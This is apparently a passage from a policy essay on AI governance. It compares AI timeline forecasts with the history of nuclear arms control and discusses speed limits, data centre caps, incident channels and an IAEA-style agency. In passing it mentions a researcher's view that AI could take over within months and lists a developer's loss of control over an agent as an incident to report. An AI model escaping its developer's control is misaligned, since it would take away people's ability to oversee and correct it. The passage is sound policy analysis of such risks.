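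The 2027 and 2050 forecasts differ partly because the first is for a superhuman AI researcher and the second is for AGI. An AI could be superhuman at AI research while still being worse than a good lawyer or accountant. But if it then improved itself at close to the pace that Chan and colleagues consider possible, it would probably not take another twenty years to learn those jobs. Someone who accepts both dates has to think that the feedback loop will slow down.

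None of these dates deserves much confidence. Within a year, AI Futures went from expecting delays to expecting a breakthrough almost at once. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admitted that their original method, based on the length of tasks AI can complete, had "huge weaknesses", partly because nobody knows what length would correspond to an automated coder. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50 percent and thinks some people are overreacting to METR's estimate. He also says a plan should work whether the crucial events come in 2027 or later.

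The forecasts also predict capability, while the case for acting before a crisis is about irreversible harm. A model could be dangerous at hacking or biology long before it can replace a research team, and a model that excels at research might do little harm if its developer contained it well. The forecasts do show that a delay as long as the one for nuclear weapons would be risky. A reader who gives the early dates even a one in five chance should not want governments to take until 2041.

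### How far the nuclear analogy holds

A forecast that AI governance will take 18 or 27 years because nuclear arms control did assumes that the two cases are closely alike, and critics have good reasons to doubt this. Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*. The differences researchers mention most often are that AI is software with many civilian uses, it develops faster, private companies lead the work, and nobody can easily check what another country is doing with it.

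In 1946, governments agreed that the bomb was terrible but could not agree on what to do about it. Researchers say that governments agree less about AI's dangers than they did about nuclear weapons after Hiroshima, but the disagreements of 1946 make that contrast look overstated.

Hatz argues that comparing AI with nuclear weapons can be useful even where the two technologies differ, because it offers concepts such as deterrence. In nuclear deterrence, neither superpower would attack because both would be destroyed. A proposal called "mutual assured AI malfunction" adapts this idea. Each country would hold back from a bid for dominance in AI because rivals could sabotage its data centres. Nuclear history also offers warnings, and it makes bold ideas more credible because leaders once seriously discussed putting atomic energy under international ownership.

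The long delay is most useful as a warning that two rivals can take decades to agree on limits even when both know the danger. That is a reason to start early, whether or not AI follows the same schedule. Boudreaux, an analyst in Hatz's review, argues that the NPT became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop the bomb from spreading. If AI needs a similar balance, an agreement may have to wait for China to catch up, as SALT I waited for the Soviet Union. But this lesson comes from a single case, and researchers cannot test it by experiment.

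### Slowing development

One remedy is to gain time. Amodei wants companies to let outside evaluators work inside them, democratic countries to coordinate limits on the rate of progress, and the United States to seek agreement with authoritarian governments. He thinks that even "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, the benefit would come from research on making models safe. Two more years would move a 2027 date to 2029, still six years short of even the shortest nuclear delay. A slowdown of this size therefore helps only if institutions also develop much faster.

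According to thezvi, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He proposes legal "speed limits" to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He has a stake in these limits, because the company he runs would have to obey them but might also benefit if they held back its competitors.

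A limit on the speed of AI development is enforceable only if compliance can be checked. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, a column in The New Indian Express, says Amodei's model for an agreement with China is SALT. It objects that satellites could count missiles, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where an AI is answering users' questions. The 1963 test ban left out underground explosions because they were also hard to verify from outside.

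A cap on data centre construction would be easier to check, because large buildings and their power supply are hard to hide. Continuations' *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence*, a post by a signatory of a public statement on superintelligence, suggests that the United States and China limit how many gigawatts of new data centres each can build. But the post assumes that AI needs huge amounts of new computing capacity to improve itself, and Chan and colleagues think software advances on existing computers might be enough. If they are right, the cap could fail to slow the most dangerous kind of acceleration.

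Governments also have to want a slowdown. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that after Amodei's essay appeared, Trump rejected the idea and the Chinese newspaper Global Times called it an attempt to curb China's AI development. Beijing has some grounds for suspicion. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei also supports restricting China's access to advanced chips and does not want a slowdown to let China overtake the United States.

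In a model described by The New Indian Express, two countries race to build AI, each weighing the advantage of winning against the harm of losing control. In one outcome, the leader pauses while the follower sprints to catch up. The follower stops sprinting when it comes to see a catastrophe as worse than it had thought, but cutting off its chips does not have the same effect. A frightening incident could therefore make a slowdown possible, but governance would again depend on a crisis.

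### Drafting agreements before a crisis

Governments can shorten the delay without slowing AI if they settle the details of an agreement before they need it, as they had partly done for the hotline and the test ban before October 1962. Chan and colleagues argue that progress during an intelligence explosion would be too fast for normal policymaking, so governments should likewise prepare measures in advance and activate them as evidence comes in.

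This would require information that exists mostly inside companies. Chan and colleagues want developers to report how much of their research AI does, how quickly their algorithms are becoming more efficient, and how they divide spending between people, experiments and AI labour. These figures would help governments see an acceleration coming and improve the estimates of *r* that the forecasts depend on. Governments can ask for them without deciding who is right about 2027. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues likewise look for measures worth taking even if progress turns out slower than feared.

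A definition of an incident would be the most useful draft for the American–Chinese incident channel. One study in Hatz's review recommends that AI developers decide in advance which events they must report. Officials could do the same for the channel, with a short list that includes the theft of a model and a developer's loss of control over an agent. They could also agree on what each side would say in its first message. This would take few resources, and neither country would have to give up any capability.

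But a draft that one side dislikes, like the Baruch Plan, does not become acceptable just because a crisis comes. A threshold written in 2026 may not cover the dangers of 2028, and a government may refuse to act when developers cross that threshold.

### An "IAEA for AI"

The IAEA is among the most discussed models for governing AI, according to Hatz, but most researchers who analyse it also stress its limits, citing the agency's difficulties with enforcement and the problem of monitoring software. Unlike plutonium, an AI model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can be copied at almost no cost by anyone who obtains them.

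An agency could instead track the advanced chips that developers need to train models. Few companies make these chips, which gives governments some leverage, although chips are harder to detect than radioactive material. Baker, whose study of nuclear verification is also in the review, thinks verifying an AI treaty could become about as manageable as verifying nuclear treaties, if governments focus on chips and develop the methods early. Counting chips would still not reveal what someone does with a stolen model that needs only a modest number of chips to run.

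The IAEA also developed slowly. If an AI agency opened at the start of 2028 and developed at the same pace, it would have its first general inspection rules in mid-2031 and would not have comprehensive inspections in the main industrial countries until about 2048. It could go faster if the United States and China, unlike the Cold War superpowers, both wanted inspections from the start.

Inspection can start on a smaller scale without a treaty. Amodei says that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, who could develop inspection methods for an agency to adopt later. The IAEA likewise learned how to do inspections at small research reactors whose owners had agreed to them. But a company can ask its embedded evaluators to leave, and evaluators from METR cannot demand entry to a data centre in China.
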